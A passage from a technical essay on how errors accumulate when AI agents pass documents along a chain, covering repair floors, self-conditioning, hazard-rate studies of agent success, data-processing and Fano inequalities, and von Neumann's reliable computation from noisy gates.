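*g*ₙ = *b*/(*a* + *b*) + [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] × (1 − *a* − *b*)ⁿ.

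If agents never repair bad entries, *b* is zero and the formula reduces to the geometric model. With any repair, the share of good entries approaches a floor of *b*/(*a* + *b*) instead of zero. If agents spoil 5% of good entries per step and repair 1% of bad ones, the floor is 17%, and if they repair 10%, the floor rises to 67%.

If both rates are 5%, the floor is one half and the formula becomes ½ + ½ × 0.9ⁿ, the same curve as for the mixed collection of documents. An average score therefore cannot distinguish a chain that repairs its mistakes from one that never does but handles some easy documents. Telling them apart requires following individual entries to see whether any that go wrong are later corrected.

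The large gaps between domains in DELEGATE-52 show that difficulty is mixed. Repair recovered only about four points in an average GPT 5.4 run. Without it, the model would have kept roughly 67%, still well above the forecast of 56%. Mixed difficulty and repeated edits probably explain more of the slowdown than repair does.

A floor can also be no better than guessing. Suppose each agent flips 5% of the marks in a "paid" or "unpaid" column at random. A wrong mark has a 5% chance of being flipped back, so *a* and *b* are equal and the column levels off at 50% correct. These repairs happen by chance, and after enough steps the column no longer shows who has paid. A floor reflects surviving content only if the repairs use something that still holds the right answer, such as a total or a spare copy.

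### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that models can fail sooner than a constant error rate predicts. They gave models a list of common words, each assigned a whole number. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs.

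To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to continue text plausibly, since the plausible continuation of a history full of mistakes is another mistake. Even with an error-free history, accuracy fell somewhat as the conversation got longer. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but the inserted errors still made them less accurate.

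Self-conditioning lowers fidelity but does not affect all-steps success, because a run fails the all-steps test at its first error and self-conditioning begins only after that. An early decline in all-steps success must therefore come from something that also affects error-free runs, such as the growing length of the conversation.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn and be right at least 80% of the time. If its error rate was constant, its accuracy was about 99.99% per addition. Strong models now usually reason before answering, so this kind of self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than it was.

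A chain of agents may also avoid this effect by starting each step in a fresh session, as DELEGATE-52 did. The next agent then receives the damaged file but no record of past mistakes. Sinha and colleagues did not test whether a damaged file has the same effect as a damaged conversation. A damaged file can also make later instructions impossible to follow. Laban and colleagues found this in 8% of the steps in the lowest-scoring round trips, because the content the instructions referred to was missing or garbled.

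### Do agents fail geometrically or faster?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) provides the strongest recent support for the geometric model. It covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of synthetic task. In one, the agent tracks several account balances and then reports one of them. In another, it follows a hidden trail from point to point by calling a tool. For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared how well a geometric curve, a straight line and a sudden drop described the fall in success as tasks got longer. The geometric curve fit best in 28 combinations and the sudden drop in the other eight.

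That result is weaker than it sounds because neither of the alternative curves flattens toward a floor, so the comparison could not have detected repair or mixed difficulty. The models tested, which included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, were also old by 2026 standards.

On the hidden trail, some models' success rates fell faster than a constant error rate per hop would predict. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run of two or four hops and in 87% of runs of eight. Squaring 87% predicts 76% for 16 hops, but the model succeeded in 13% of those runs. The success rates in this part of the study are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs and could be quite inaccurate.

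Mittal also reports that the hazard rate rises during a run, citing a fall in average accuracy per step from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But these averages include runs that had already gone wrong. If an agent rarely recovers from a mistake, as Mittal found, failed runs keep adding wrong steps, and average accuracy falls even if the hazard rate is constant. Measuring the hazard rate would require counting only the runs that were still correct before each step.

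Mittal's paper takes an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects success rates of 42% at eight steps and 24% at 100. But a constant reliability of 0.61 would give about 2% at eight steps and practically zero at 100. Perhaps the projections average separate forecasts for each model and task, including some with near-perfect reliability. In that case they would mix tasks of different difficulty, and a constant rate of 0.61 would not describe any of the individual forecasts.

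Mittal found that shortening the history the agent could consult made success fall faster with task length. Sinha and colleagues had found that removing the history helped against self-conditioning. The two results are compatible, because a history contains both old mistakes and information the agent still needs, and which matters more depends on the task.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) conclude in *Beyond pass@1* that success falls faster than the geometric model predicts. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Average success was 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

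Two models are cited as evidence of faster decay. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks. If the half-hour to two-hour tasks are treated as four times as long, a constant error rate predicts 33% success on them, but the model scored 22.2%. Mistral Nemo fell to 12.1% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, against a forecast of 28.6%.

The same rule gives mixed results when applied to all ten models. On the 5-to-30-minute tasks, six models scored below the forecast, one of them only barely. On the tasks of half an hour to two hours, eight scored above it, and the average score was 50.5%, compared with an average forecast of 46%. The factor of four is also a guess. A task that takes a person an hour is much more than four times as long as one that takes five minutes, and a larger factor would put the forecasts far below the scores.

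Khanal and colleagues attribute fast decay to correlated errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. But for a given error rate per step, this kind of correlation raises the chance that every step succeeds. In a 20-step workflow with a 5% chance of error at each step, 36% of runs are error-free if the errors are independent, but 95% are if all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs. Persistent confusion reduces the number of error-free runs only if it also raises the error rate of runs that have not yet gone wrong.

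### Half-lives and falling hazard rates

METR, a research organization, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Its 2025 study tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, this was 59 minutes.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter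 of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He did not run a formal statistical test of the fit, and he presented the model as a starting assumption.

The May 2025 version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* adds that dividing the hazard rate by some factor at every point lengthens all the horizons by the same factor, whatever the shape of the curve. METR had found the 50% and 80% horizons doubling at almost the same pace, about every seven months. This suggests that newer agents were becoming less likely to fail at all task lengths, and to a similar degree.

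People did not fit the half-life model. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the 12-hour ones. A constant hazard would put the second figure at 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which halves the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalyzed the METR data with the Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter *k* for how the hazard changes. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

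½ raised to the power (*t*/*T*)ᵏ.

The hazard is constant when *k* is 1, falls with length when *k* is below 1 and rises when it is above. Every model came out below 1. Ord then withdrew his hypothesis. Writing in February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, puts typical agents at about 0.6 and humans at about 0.37. The formula gives these success rates:

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Typical agent (*k* = 0.6) | Humans (*k* = 0.37) |
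|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower *k* predicts more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. The difference is large at the high reliability companies mostly need. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, constant hazard puts the 99% horizon at 52 seconds, while a *k* of 0.6 puts it at about three seconds. The Weibull curve may not be right either. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does. The data lie mostly in the middle of the curve, where all these formulas nearly agree, and Ord concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons with any confidence.

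METR's data show whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong. The falling hazard therefore comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, and doesn't establish that an agent becomes safer as it works. Ord pointed out in his original essay that some tasks are probably easier per minute than others. Pooling them would produce a falling hazard even if the hazard within each task were constant, as with the mixed collection of documents. The same applies to the human figure, which combines people of different abilities.

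### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things, and some of their disagreement follows from that:

| Study | What they measured | Unit of length | What they pooled | Compared with geometric decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | Share of content kept | Round trip of two edits | 310 sets of documents | Slower |
| Sinha and colleagues | Runs with no error so far | One addition | Repeats of one simple task | Faster, without reasoning |
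| Mittal | Correct final answer | One operation or hop | Runs within one kind of task | About the same, with some sudden drops |
| Khanal and colleagues | Task completed | Range of human working time | Tasks from three fields | Mixed |
| Ord, after Hamilton | Task completed | Minute of human work | 170 varied tasks | Slower |

A correct final answer is a different standard from fidelity or all-steps success. In Mittal's ledger task, an agent that loses track of one account still passes if the question is about another. In Sinha and colleagues' strict count, one error ends the run, even if the total later happens to be right.

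The shape of the curve can depend on whether task length is measured in human time or tool calls. In Khanal and colleagues' benchmark, document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. From the shortest tasks to the longest, partial-credit scores barely fell for document work (0.74 to 0.71) but fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software. A constant error rate per step would produce a similarly flat line for document work, plotted against human time, if the number of steps hardly grew.

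Pooling is probably the most important reason the results differ. The two analyses that found slower decay both averaged over very different items, while the steepest declines came from repeats of a single, uniform task. A company that sends thousands of assorted documents through a chain can plan with the pooled average, but someone with one difficult document cannot. In the mixed collection described earlier, documents keep an average of 50% of their content after 50 rounds, but the fragile ones keep only 0.5%.

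## What does information theory forbid when nothing is corrected between steps?

The curves fitted to these experiments show what particular agents lost, and better agents might lose less. A loss that no agent can avoid must come from limits on the information available at each step. In the ledger chain, the agent at step 8 sees only the file from step 7 and an instruction. If step 7 deleted a payee's name and nothing else in the file hints at it, even a more capable model at step 8 could only leave a gap or guess.

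The data-processing inequality turns this into a theorem. Let *U* be the original ledger, *X* the file after one step and *Y* the file after the next. If *Y* depends on *U* only through *X*, then

*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*U*; *X*),

where *I* is mutual information. From one step to the next, the information about the original can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise. This holds however often the agents err, and whether or not their errors are independent. The only condition concerns access: no step may get information about this particular ledger from anywhere except the previous file.

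The inequality doesn't rule out repairs. Suppose one agent writes $1,520 instead of $1,250, but the ledger has a running balance beside each entry. A later agent can subtract one balance from the next and restore the right amount. This raises fidelity, which measures how much of the file is right as it stands. Mutual information, which limits what the best possible reader could recover from the file, stays the same because the balances already contained the answer.

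### A single bit passed down a chain

A chain of binary symmetric channels shows how fast information can disappear. Take the "paid" or "unpaid" column again, with equal numbers of each, and suppose that every agent flips each mark with probability *p*. Later agents can flip a wrong mark back by chance, so this is the earlier model of damage and repair with both rates equal to *p*. After *n* steps, the chance that a mark is wrong is

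(1 − (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ)/2.

The table uses *p* = 1%. The last column shows what would happen if the agents instead erased 1% of the marks at each step and left visible gaps.

| Steps | Marks that still match | Bits of information per mark, with flips | Bits of information per mark, with erasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 83% | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 68% | 0.10 | 0.61 |
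| 100 | 57% | 0.013 | 0.37 |

With erasures, the geometric model is exact. With flips, information disappears much faster than the share of matching marks suggests. After 100 steps, 57% of the marks still match, but coin tosses would match 50%. Nobody, however capable, can do better than 57% using only the last file. A chain that kept several copies at each stage and compared them could do better, but its agents would then be correcting errors between steps.

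### From lost bits to wrong answers

Fano's inequality converts missing information into a minimum error rate. Suppose a field has *M* equally likely values and the file contains *I* bits of information about it. Any method of working out the value from the file has an error rate *e* that satisfies

*h*(*e*) + *e* log₂(*M* − 1) ≥ log₂ *M* − *I*.

The right side is the uncertainty that remains about the field. The left side is the most uncertainty that a reader with error rate *e* can have. The first term on the left uses the same function *h* as the capacity formula and accounts for uncertainty about whether the answer is wrong. The second term accounts for uncertainty about which other value is correct when the answer is wrong.

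If each ledger entry has one of 64 expense categories, stored in six bits, and each bit flips with probability 1% per step, about 2.1 of the six bits of information remain after 20 steps. Fano's inequality then implies that at least 48% of the categories will be wrong, however the reader decodes them. The actual figure is 66%, because all six bits have to be right, and real chains can also do much worse than the limit.

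The same formula can convert an error rate into a minimum amount of information. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small models a prompt that assigned a word to a name, followed it with filler text, and asked for the word. There were about 50 possible words, so identifying the right one took about 5.6 bits. In one test, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right word above the other candidates in 25.5% of trials, so its choices carried at least 0.64 bits of information about the answer.

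When the model chose a wrong word, a simple classifier trained on its internal activations could identify the right one 74% of the time, so more information had reached the model than its word choices reflected. Likewise, an agent can receive a file that contains everything it needs and still give a wrong answer. Theorems about lost information don't cover such failures, because the information is still there.

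### Does every step have to lose something?

The basic inequality allows a chain that never loses anything, such as a script that copies a file 100 times. To show that loss is unavoidable, one needs a stronger version, which Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey in detail. It uses the contraction coefficient, the largest fraction of mutual information that a channel can let through:

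η = the maximum of *I*(*U*; *Y*) / *I*(*U*; *X*),

taken over every possible message *U* and every way of encoding it in *X*. If every step has a coefficient of at most η, at most a fraction ηⁿ of the information survives *n* steps.

For the binary symmetric channel, η is (1 − 2*p*)², or 0.9604 when *p* is 1%. The bound allows at most 0.446 bits per mark after 20 steps and 0.018 after 100. The exact figures are 0.351 and 0.013, so the bound is reasonably tight.

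The coefficient for a real agent is either 1 or so close to 1 that the bound is useless. If it were 0.96 over all possible documents, every chain of such agents would lose almost all the information in the original within a few hundred steps, however the original was encoded.

The coefficient is exactly 1 when some pair of inputs can never lead to the same output. This is true of any deterministic step that doesn't turn every input into the same file. For example, converting dollars to euros rounds $10.03 and $10.04 to the same amount but always keeps $10 and $20 apart, so its coefficient is 1. A coefficient of 1 therefore means that at least one distinction can pass through intact, not that the step is lossless. In that case, the strong inequality adds nothing to the basic one.

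A model that samples its output at random can in principle produce any text from any input, which would put its coefficient slightly below 1. Polyanskiy and Wu give a formula in which the coefficient equals the highest possible squared correlation between a feature of the input and a feature of the output, so the feature that survives best determines it. Suppose someone sends one bit down the chain, using a ledger to mean "yes" and a cake recipe to mean "no". If an agent turns one into something resembling the other once in a million steps, the coefficient is at least (1 − 0.000002)², or about 0.999996. After 100 steps, the bound would still allow 99.96% of the information to survive. The chain could garble every figure in the ledger and still satisfy this bound, as long as the result looked like a ledger.

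Polyanskiy and Wu also describe curves that give the most information that can come out of a channel for each amount that goes in. These curves can show a loss even when the coefficient is 1. But computing one for a language model would require its output probabilities for every document.

The bound is useful only when the set of possible messages is small. An accountant, for example, might care only about a field with eight possible categories. She could run a step many times on each category and count the outputs. The output distributions for any two categories overlap to some degree, and one minus the smallest overlap is an upper limit on the coefficient. If the smallest overlap is 4%, the coefficient is at most 0.96, and at most 1.7% of the information survives 100 steps. This bound, computed from the category field alone, doesn't apply if the rest of the file contains clues to the category.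 If the payee is a stationery shop, a later agent can work out that the category was office supplies.

Karim and colleagues use the strong inequality to explain why their models did worse as the filler text got longer. They treat the filler as a chain of noisy steps and multiply the coefficients. But a language model can look back at any earlier part of its prompt, so the information does not have to pass through the filler. The paper also states that the decay is exactly geometric for a channel that copies its input with some probability and otherwise outputs noise. This is true only if the receiver can tell the noise from a copy, as with erasures. A channel that flips 1% of bits is equivalent to one that copies 98% of them and replaces the rest with coin tosses, and it lets through 0.92 bits per bit sent, not 0.98.

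### Where an uncorrected chain ends up

As the original fades, something else has to determine what the artifact contains. In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analyzed chains of Bayesian learners in which each learns from examples produced by the one before. Each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives every hypothesis before seeing any examples, and updates those probabilities using the examples. If each learner then picks a hypothesis at random according to its updated probabilities, the chain converges to the prior.

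Suppose the current hypothesis is a random draw from the prior. The examples it generates then follow exactly the distribution the next learner expects, so that learner's updated probabilities equal the prior on average, and the hypothesis it picks is also a random draw from the prior. A chain that reaches the prior therefore stays there. If the examples are noisy enough that any hypothesis can give way to any other, every chain eventually reaches the prior.

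Imagine agents that pass on notes about a purchase, which was either office supplies or an operating system. The agents expect office supplies 80% of the time, and a note points to the right answer 90% of the time. After five handovers, the probability that the agent concludes "operating system" is 23% if the purchase was an operating system and 19% if it was office supplies. By then the answer barely depends on what was bought. Yet if 80% of purchases are in fact office supplies, the share of right answers settles at 68% as handovers continue, because the agents' expectations match the actual share of purchases.

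The outcome depends on how the agents choose. If they always picked the more probable reading, the same chain would settle at 50% for each. Language models also may not behave like Bayesian learners of either kind.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, avoid that assumption and look directly for attractors, which are values that a chain approaches from many starting points. They ran chains of 50 model calls on 20 human-written texts, asking the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They measured each version's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, then fitted a line for each property to predict its final value from its original value. A flat line would mean that all chains ended at the same value, wherever they started.

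Toxicity had stronger attractors than length, and the open-ended tasks had stronger ones than the instruction to rephrase without changing the meaning. The distribution of a property after many steps often differed significantly from its distribution after one, so a single-step test would have missed the drift. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024. An attractor shows a loss of information about only one property, since two texts can end up equally polite while telling different stories. If something similar happens in business documents, unusual entries are probably most at risk, because a model is likely to replace them with more typical ones.

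### Getting information from outside the chain

The data-processing inequality stops applying as soon as a step gets information about the original from somewhere other than the previous output. An agent can reread the source, use a tool such as a database, or rely on what the model learned in training. A model can correct a misquoted line from *Hamlet* because the play was in its training data, but it can't correct the payees in an unpublished ledger this way.

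In Karim and colleagues' experiment with 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 when software restated the correct word every 128 tokens. The software already knew the answer, so the result shows how much rereading the source can help, but not that a model can find the right passage by itself.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to teams of agents. The March version compares a network of planners, workers and reviewers with a single decision maker who has all the same information and uses it perfectly. It proves that no network can beat this decision maker unless new information comes in from outside. For a chain scored by logarithmic loss, which penalizes giving a low probability to the truth, the losses at each handover add up exactly to the total loss. In the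 chain of 1% flips, the first step loses 0.081 bits, the 20th loses 0.016, and the total over all 20 steps is 0.65.

In their experiments, GPT-4.1 mini working alone answered 90.7% of questions correctly. Relays of two, three and five agents got 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5%. The later agents never saw the question, so a sensibly designed relay would lose less accuracy. On questions about fictional entities, which the model could not have learned about in training, access to a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%.

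Even under the theorem, a second agent can be useful without new information, because a real model is not an ideal decision maker. For example, a reviewer with the same file can catch an arithmetic mistake. The October rewrite of the paper distinguishes making better use of a report from getting new access to the source. In one test, a planner used short reports to assign resources to tasks and got five of eight cases right. A reviewer with the same reports also got five right, while one who could open the full records got all eight, after reading an average of 2.25 more records per case. Eight cases is a small sample, but Ao and colleagues also calculated the best possible decision from each set of reports. The planner had already made that decision every time, so more thought about the same reports could not have helped.

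The rewrite also shows that the best note for the next step may be bad for later steps. Suppose an inspector can send only ten bits. She can report which of ten regular suppliers are available, or which of 1,024 locations has the only backup supplier. If fewer than 5% of requests are for the backup, the first report answers more than 95% of requests immediately, but finding the backup could take 1,023 checks. The second report answers only about half of the requests immediately, but each of the rest takes only one check.

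*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a simpler case of a handoff that destroys information even though no agent makes a mistake. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that they match. Together, the reports contain no information about the answer, although the two facts would settle it. In a more complicated version of the task, combining the agents' probability estimates gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the facts gave 60 out of 60. In another set of nine tests, the calculated loss of information predicted the performance penalty of Qwen3.5-27B to within 0.03 bits. The calculation was possible because these were artificial tasks with known probabilities.

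Letting the receiver ask a question can also reduce how much the sender has to send. If one agent has a table of 64 yes-or-no entries and doesn't know which one the other needs, it has to send about 64 bits. If the other agent asks first, the question takes six bits and the answer takes one. With 64 tokens for the whole exchange, both Qwen models that Chu and Shen tested answered all 100 cases when they could ask first, and 74 when the table had to be sent first. A third model, Gemma-4-E4B, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and gained nothing from being able to ask first, with 35 correct answers against 37. For Qwen3.5-27B, a compact encoding of the whole table removed the difference. But with a table of 1,024 entries, the same model misread 3 of 25 even though the full table had arrived, and got all 25 right when it had more room to reason.

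Most of the chains in the earlier experiments ran in one direction. The data-processing inequality does not apply when an agent can question its predecessor or open the file its predecessor started from.

### Is error bounded, or disorder inevitable?

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, argue that errors across a series of tool calls grow at most linearly, which they say rules out an exponential blowup. They give each call a distortion score between 0 and 1 and add up the scores. Because each score is at most 1, the total for *T* calls can't exceed *T*, so the linear limit follows from the scoring system and would hold for any agent.

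The theorem limits how far the total error can stray from its average. It treats the best running forecast of the final total as a martingale, a quantity whose next change is zero on average. It also assumes that the effect of any one response on later errors shrinks geometrically. Under the paper's main settings, the total after *T* calls stays within about 10.6√*T* of its average with 95% probability. For 60 calls, the longest series tested, this margin is 82, which is uninformative because the total cannot exceed 60. At the observed average of about 0.5 per call, the bound becomes informative only after about 450 calls. The limits in the paper's charts are much tighter because they use a smaller constant than the theorem does.

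The assumption of fading influence suits an agent that looks up a new fact at each call. Fan and colleagues compare each response with its own correct answer, and an early mistake may have little effect on the tenth lookup. But in a ledger, an error like the $1,520 entry remains until somebody corrects it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* that longer reasoning within a single model can tolerate larger changes to the input, but even an infinitely long process does not eliminate their effect.

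Fan and colleagues also report that "semantic weighting" cuts distortion by 80%. The reduction comes from changing the score to give less weight to matching facts and more to general similarity of meaning, so the agents' answers may not have improved at all.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) concludes the opposite, that disorder in agent systems inevitably grows, and does so exponentially. Liu defines disorder as a weighted average of shortfalls in transmission, task accuracy and consistency between sessions. This average can never exceed 1, so it cannot grow exponentially forever. At the growth rate Liu estimates, disorder increases tenfold in 500 rounds, so a system that started at 0.2 would reach 2, twice the maximum.

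Liu's own measurements don't show disorder growing exponentially either. It rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Consistency was 100% after one hop, 87.4% after two, 74.1% after three, 51.8% after five and 23.5% after ten. Each hop lost roughly 13% to 16% of the remaining consistency, which is close to the geometric model.

The claim that degradation is inevitable depends on 22 premises about agent systems, including that receivers have no built-in way to verify what they receive and that systems have no mechanism for removing accumulated errors. Those premises nearly guarantee some decline. Even then, information theory shows only that information cannot increase, so it may stay constant. Liu says the principle applies only without "external deterministic constraints" and proposes a system of such constraints as the remedy. In the paper's relay tests, unprotected agents preserved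 between 86% and 96% of the key points. When the sender and receiver confirmed each message in two stages, they preserved 100% in every scenario.

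## What can be guaranteed when every step is itself unreliable?

Confirming each handover, as Liu's agents did, protects a chain only as far as the confirmation is reliable, and a model that reads the message back can make mistakes too. Shannon's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the encoder and decoder never err and that only the channel between them is noisy. In a chain, the agents that repair the ledger also make mistakes, and between repairs they have to transform it, for example by converting dollars to euros.

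In a noisy computer, noisy parts also have to do the encoding and decoding. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, points out how much this matters. A binary symmetric channel has positive capacity at any flip probability below one half. At 30%, the capacity is still about 0.12 bits per bit sent, so a perfect encoder and decoder could get any message through. But nobody can build a reliable computer from three-input components that each give the wrong answer 30% of the time.

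### Relays that process short blocks

A line of relays is a useful intermediate case, because the links are noisy but the relays work perfectly. *On Capacity of Line Networks* (Niesen, Fragouli and Tuninetti, 2007) studies a series of identical noisy channels with a relay between each channel and the next. The source and destination can use codes of any complexity. The only restriction is that each relay processes blocks of *N* symbols, one block at a time.

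If the block length *N* can be as large as needed, a line of any number of hops has the same capacity as a single hop, because each relay decodes the message, removes the errors and encodes it again. If *N* is fixed, the achievable rate falls as hops are added, toward the rate of the best zero-error code of that length. Such a code uses only blocks that the channel can never confuse with each other. A binary symmetric channel can turn any block into any other, so its zero-error rate is zero, and the achievable rate approaches zero as hops are added.

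Small blocks show why. A 1% chance of flipping a bit is equivalent to a 2% chance of replacing it with the result of a coin toss, so a block of three bits has a 0.02³ chance, or eight in a million, of becoming pure noise on any given hop. The relay then cannot recover any of the original block. Over a million hops, the chance of avoiding this is about 0.03%, so at most that fraction of the information arrives, whatever the relays do.

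The chance of decoding a block wrongly falls exponentially with its length, so block length has to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of *n* to keep the total risk constant over *n* hops. Niesen and colleagues proved that this growth is enough to maintain any rate below capacity. For binary symmetric channels, it is also necessary.

Repetition is the simplest code a relay can use. In the next table, each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping at each hop, and each relay takes a majority vote and sends out fresh copies of the result. The figures are the chances that the final majority vote is wrong.

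| Copies | 100 hops | 1,000 hops | 10,000 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 22% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.9% |
| 7 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

Any fixed number of copies eventually fails as the line gets longer, but in this range two extra copies more than offset a tenfold increase in length. Unlike the codes in the theorem, repetition delivers fewer bits per channel use as the number of copies grows.

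Some channels have symbols that noise never confuses with one another. One example has five symbols arranged in a ring, and each arrives either as itself or as the next symbol along. If the relays forward what they receive, each hop can move a symbol further around the ring, and the information is eventually lost. But if the source uses only two symbols that the channel cannot confuse, and each relay restores the original symbol before forwarding it, one bit per symbol survives any number of hops.

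Agents might confuse "office supplies" with "office furniture" fairly often, but hardly ever with "travel". A chain that only needed to separate office costs from travel, and restored the standard label at every step, would stay accurate for much longer than one that had to preserve every category. *Upper Bound Scalability on Achievable Rates of Batched Codes for Line Networks* (2020) adds that fixed blocks are still enough if only a fixed number of the channels lack a zero-error code. So if a model performs five steps and ordinary software performs the rest, adding more software steps doesn't force any further loss.

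### A computer made of unreliable parts

The relays in that model never make a mistake, and they never compute anything new. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped both simplifications in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. He asked whether a machine could compute reliably if every part of it sometimes failed. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he guessed that it could because animal brains carry out long chains of computation with noisy components.

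His components are logic gates, which take in a few bits and put out one. Each gate gives the wrong bit with probability *e*, independently of the others, so the machine's answer can't be more reliable than its last gate. Pippenger (1986) notes in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* that without any correction, a machine with *L* gates fails with probability at most *Le*. This guarantee is worthless for a long computation, since with an error rate of 1% the bound reaches 100% at 100 gates.

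Von Neumann's remedy begins with three copies of the machine, all working on the same input. A majority gate takes the three results and outputs the bit that occurs at least twice. If each copy is wrong with probability *a*, independently, the output is wrong with probability

*a*′ = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*a*² − 2*a*³).

The last factor is the formula for three copies and a vote, and the rest accounts for mistakes by the majority gate. Three such outputs can feed another majority gate, and so on. If *e* is 1% and the initial inputs are perfect, the error rate is 1% after one layer and 1.029% after two, and it settles at about 1.031% however many layers follow. An uncorrected chain has an error rate of 43% after 100 steps.

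With *e* at 20%, the same procedure gives error rates of 20%, 26% and 30%, and eventually 50%. The error rate settles at

½ × [1 − √((1 − 6*e*)/(1 − 2*e*))],

which is below one half only if *e* is below 1/6. At or above 1/6, the gate adds more errors than the vote removes.

So far, the three inputs have been ones that should always agree, like copies of one mark in the ledger. Gates that compute something new often have inputs that correctly differ, so the other inputs can't outvote a wrong one. The error rate of such a gate can be as high as *e* + 3*a*. Von Neumann therefore alternated layers of computing gates with layers of majority gates. His proof needs *e* to be below 0.73%, a much stricter limit than 1/6, because each correcting layer has to offset the errors added by the computing layer.

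Pippenger's 1986 survey analyzes a similar alternation using gates that output the minority of three bits. This scheme tolerates noisier parts. At a gate error rate of 1.6%, one correcting step for every computing step is enough to keep about 95.6% of the signals correct, and it roughly doubles the length of the computation. With more correcting steps, the scheme works up to a gate error rate of about 9.5%.

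Each layer needs three separate copies of everything before it, so a computation with 160 consecutive steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates. Von Neumann called this impractical and proposed a second construction, which he named multiplexing.

In multiplexing, every wire becomes a bundle of *N* wires that should all carry the same bit, and *N* gates do the work of each original gate. After each operation, a restoring stage splits the wires, shuffles them at random and passes them through majority gates in groups of three. If 21% of the wires in a large bundle are wrong, one pass through error-free majority gates reduces that to about 12%. A bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, as a 0 if at most 7% do, and as a malfunction otherwise. The bundle stays the same size from one step to the next, so the machine no longer triples in size with each layer.

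Von Neumann worked through the case of gates that fail 0.5% of the time, about half the 1.07% maximum his design can tolerate. A later editor recalculated that a bundle of 5,000 wires malfunctions about six times in a million operations, and one of 10,000 about three times in ten billion. Doubling the bundle allows a computation about 20,000 times as long at the same overall risk. To choose a bundle size, the designer divides the acceptable risk by the number of operations. By this method, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which was far beyond the technology of the time.

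Von Neumann's argument for the size of these machines was partly heuristic. Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved that a computation with *L* reliable gates needs at most on the order of *L* log *L* noisy ones. Some functions need that many, but Pippenger showed that a constant-factor increase is enough for almost all functions.

The shuffling is also important because, without it, wires from the same faulty gate can repeatedly feed the same majority gate and outvote the correct wire. Von Neumann warned that in a network with feedback, errors could persist this way indefinitely.

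### The most noise any design can stand

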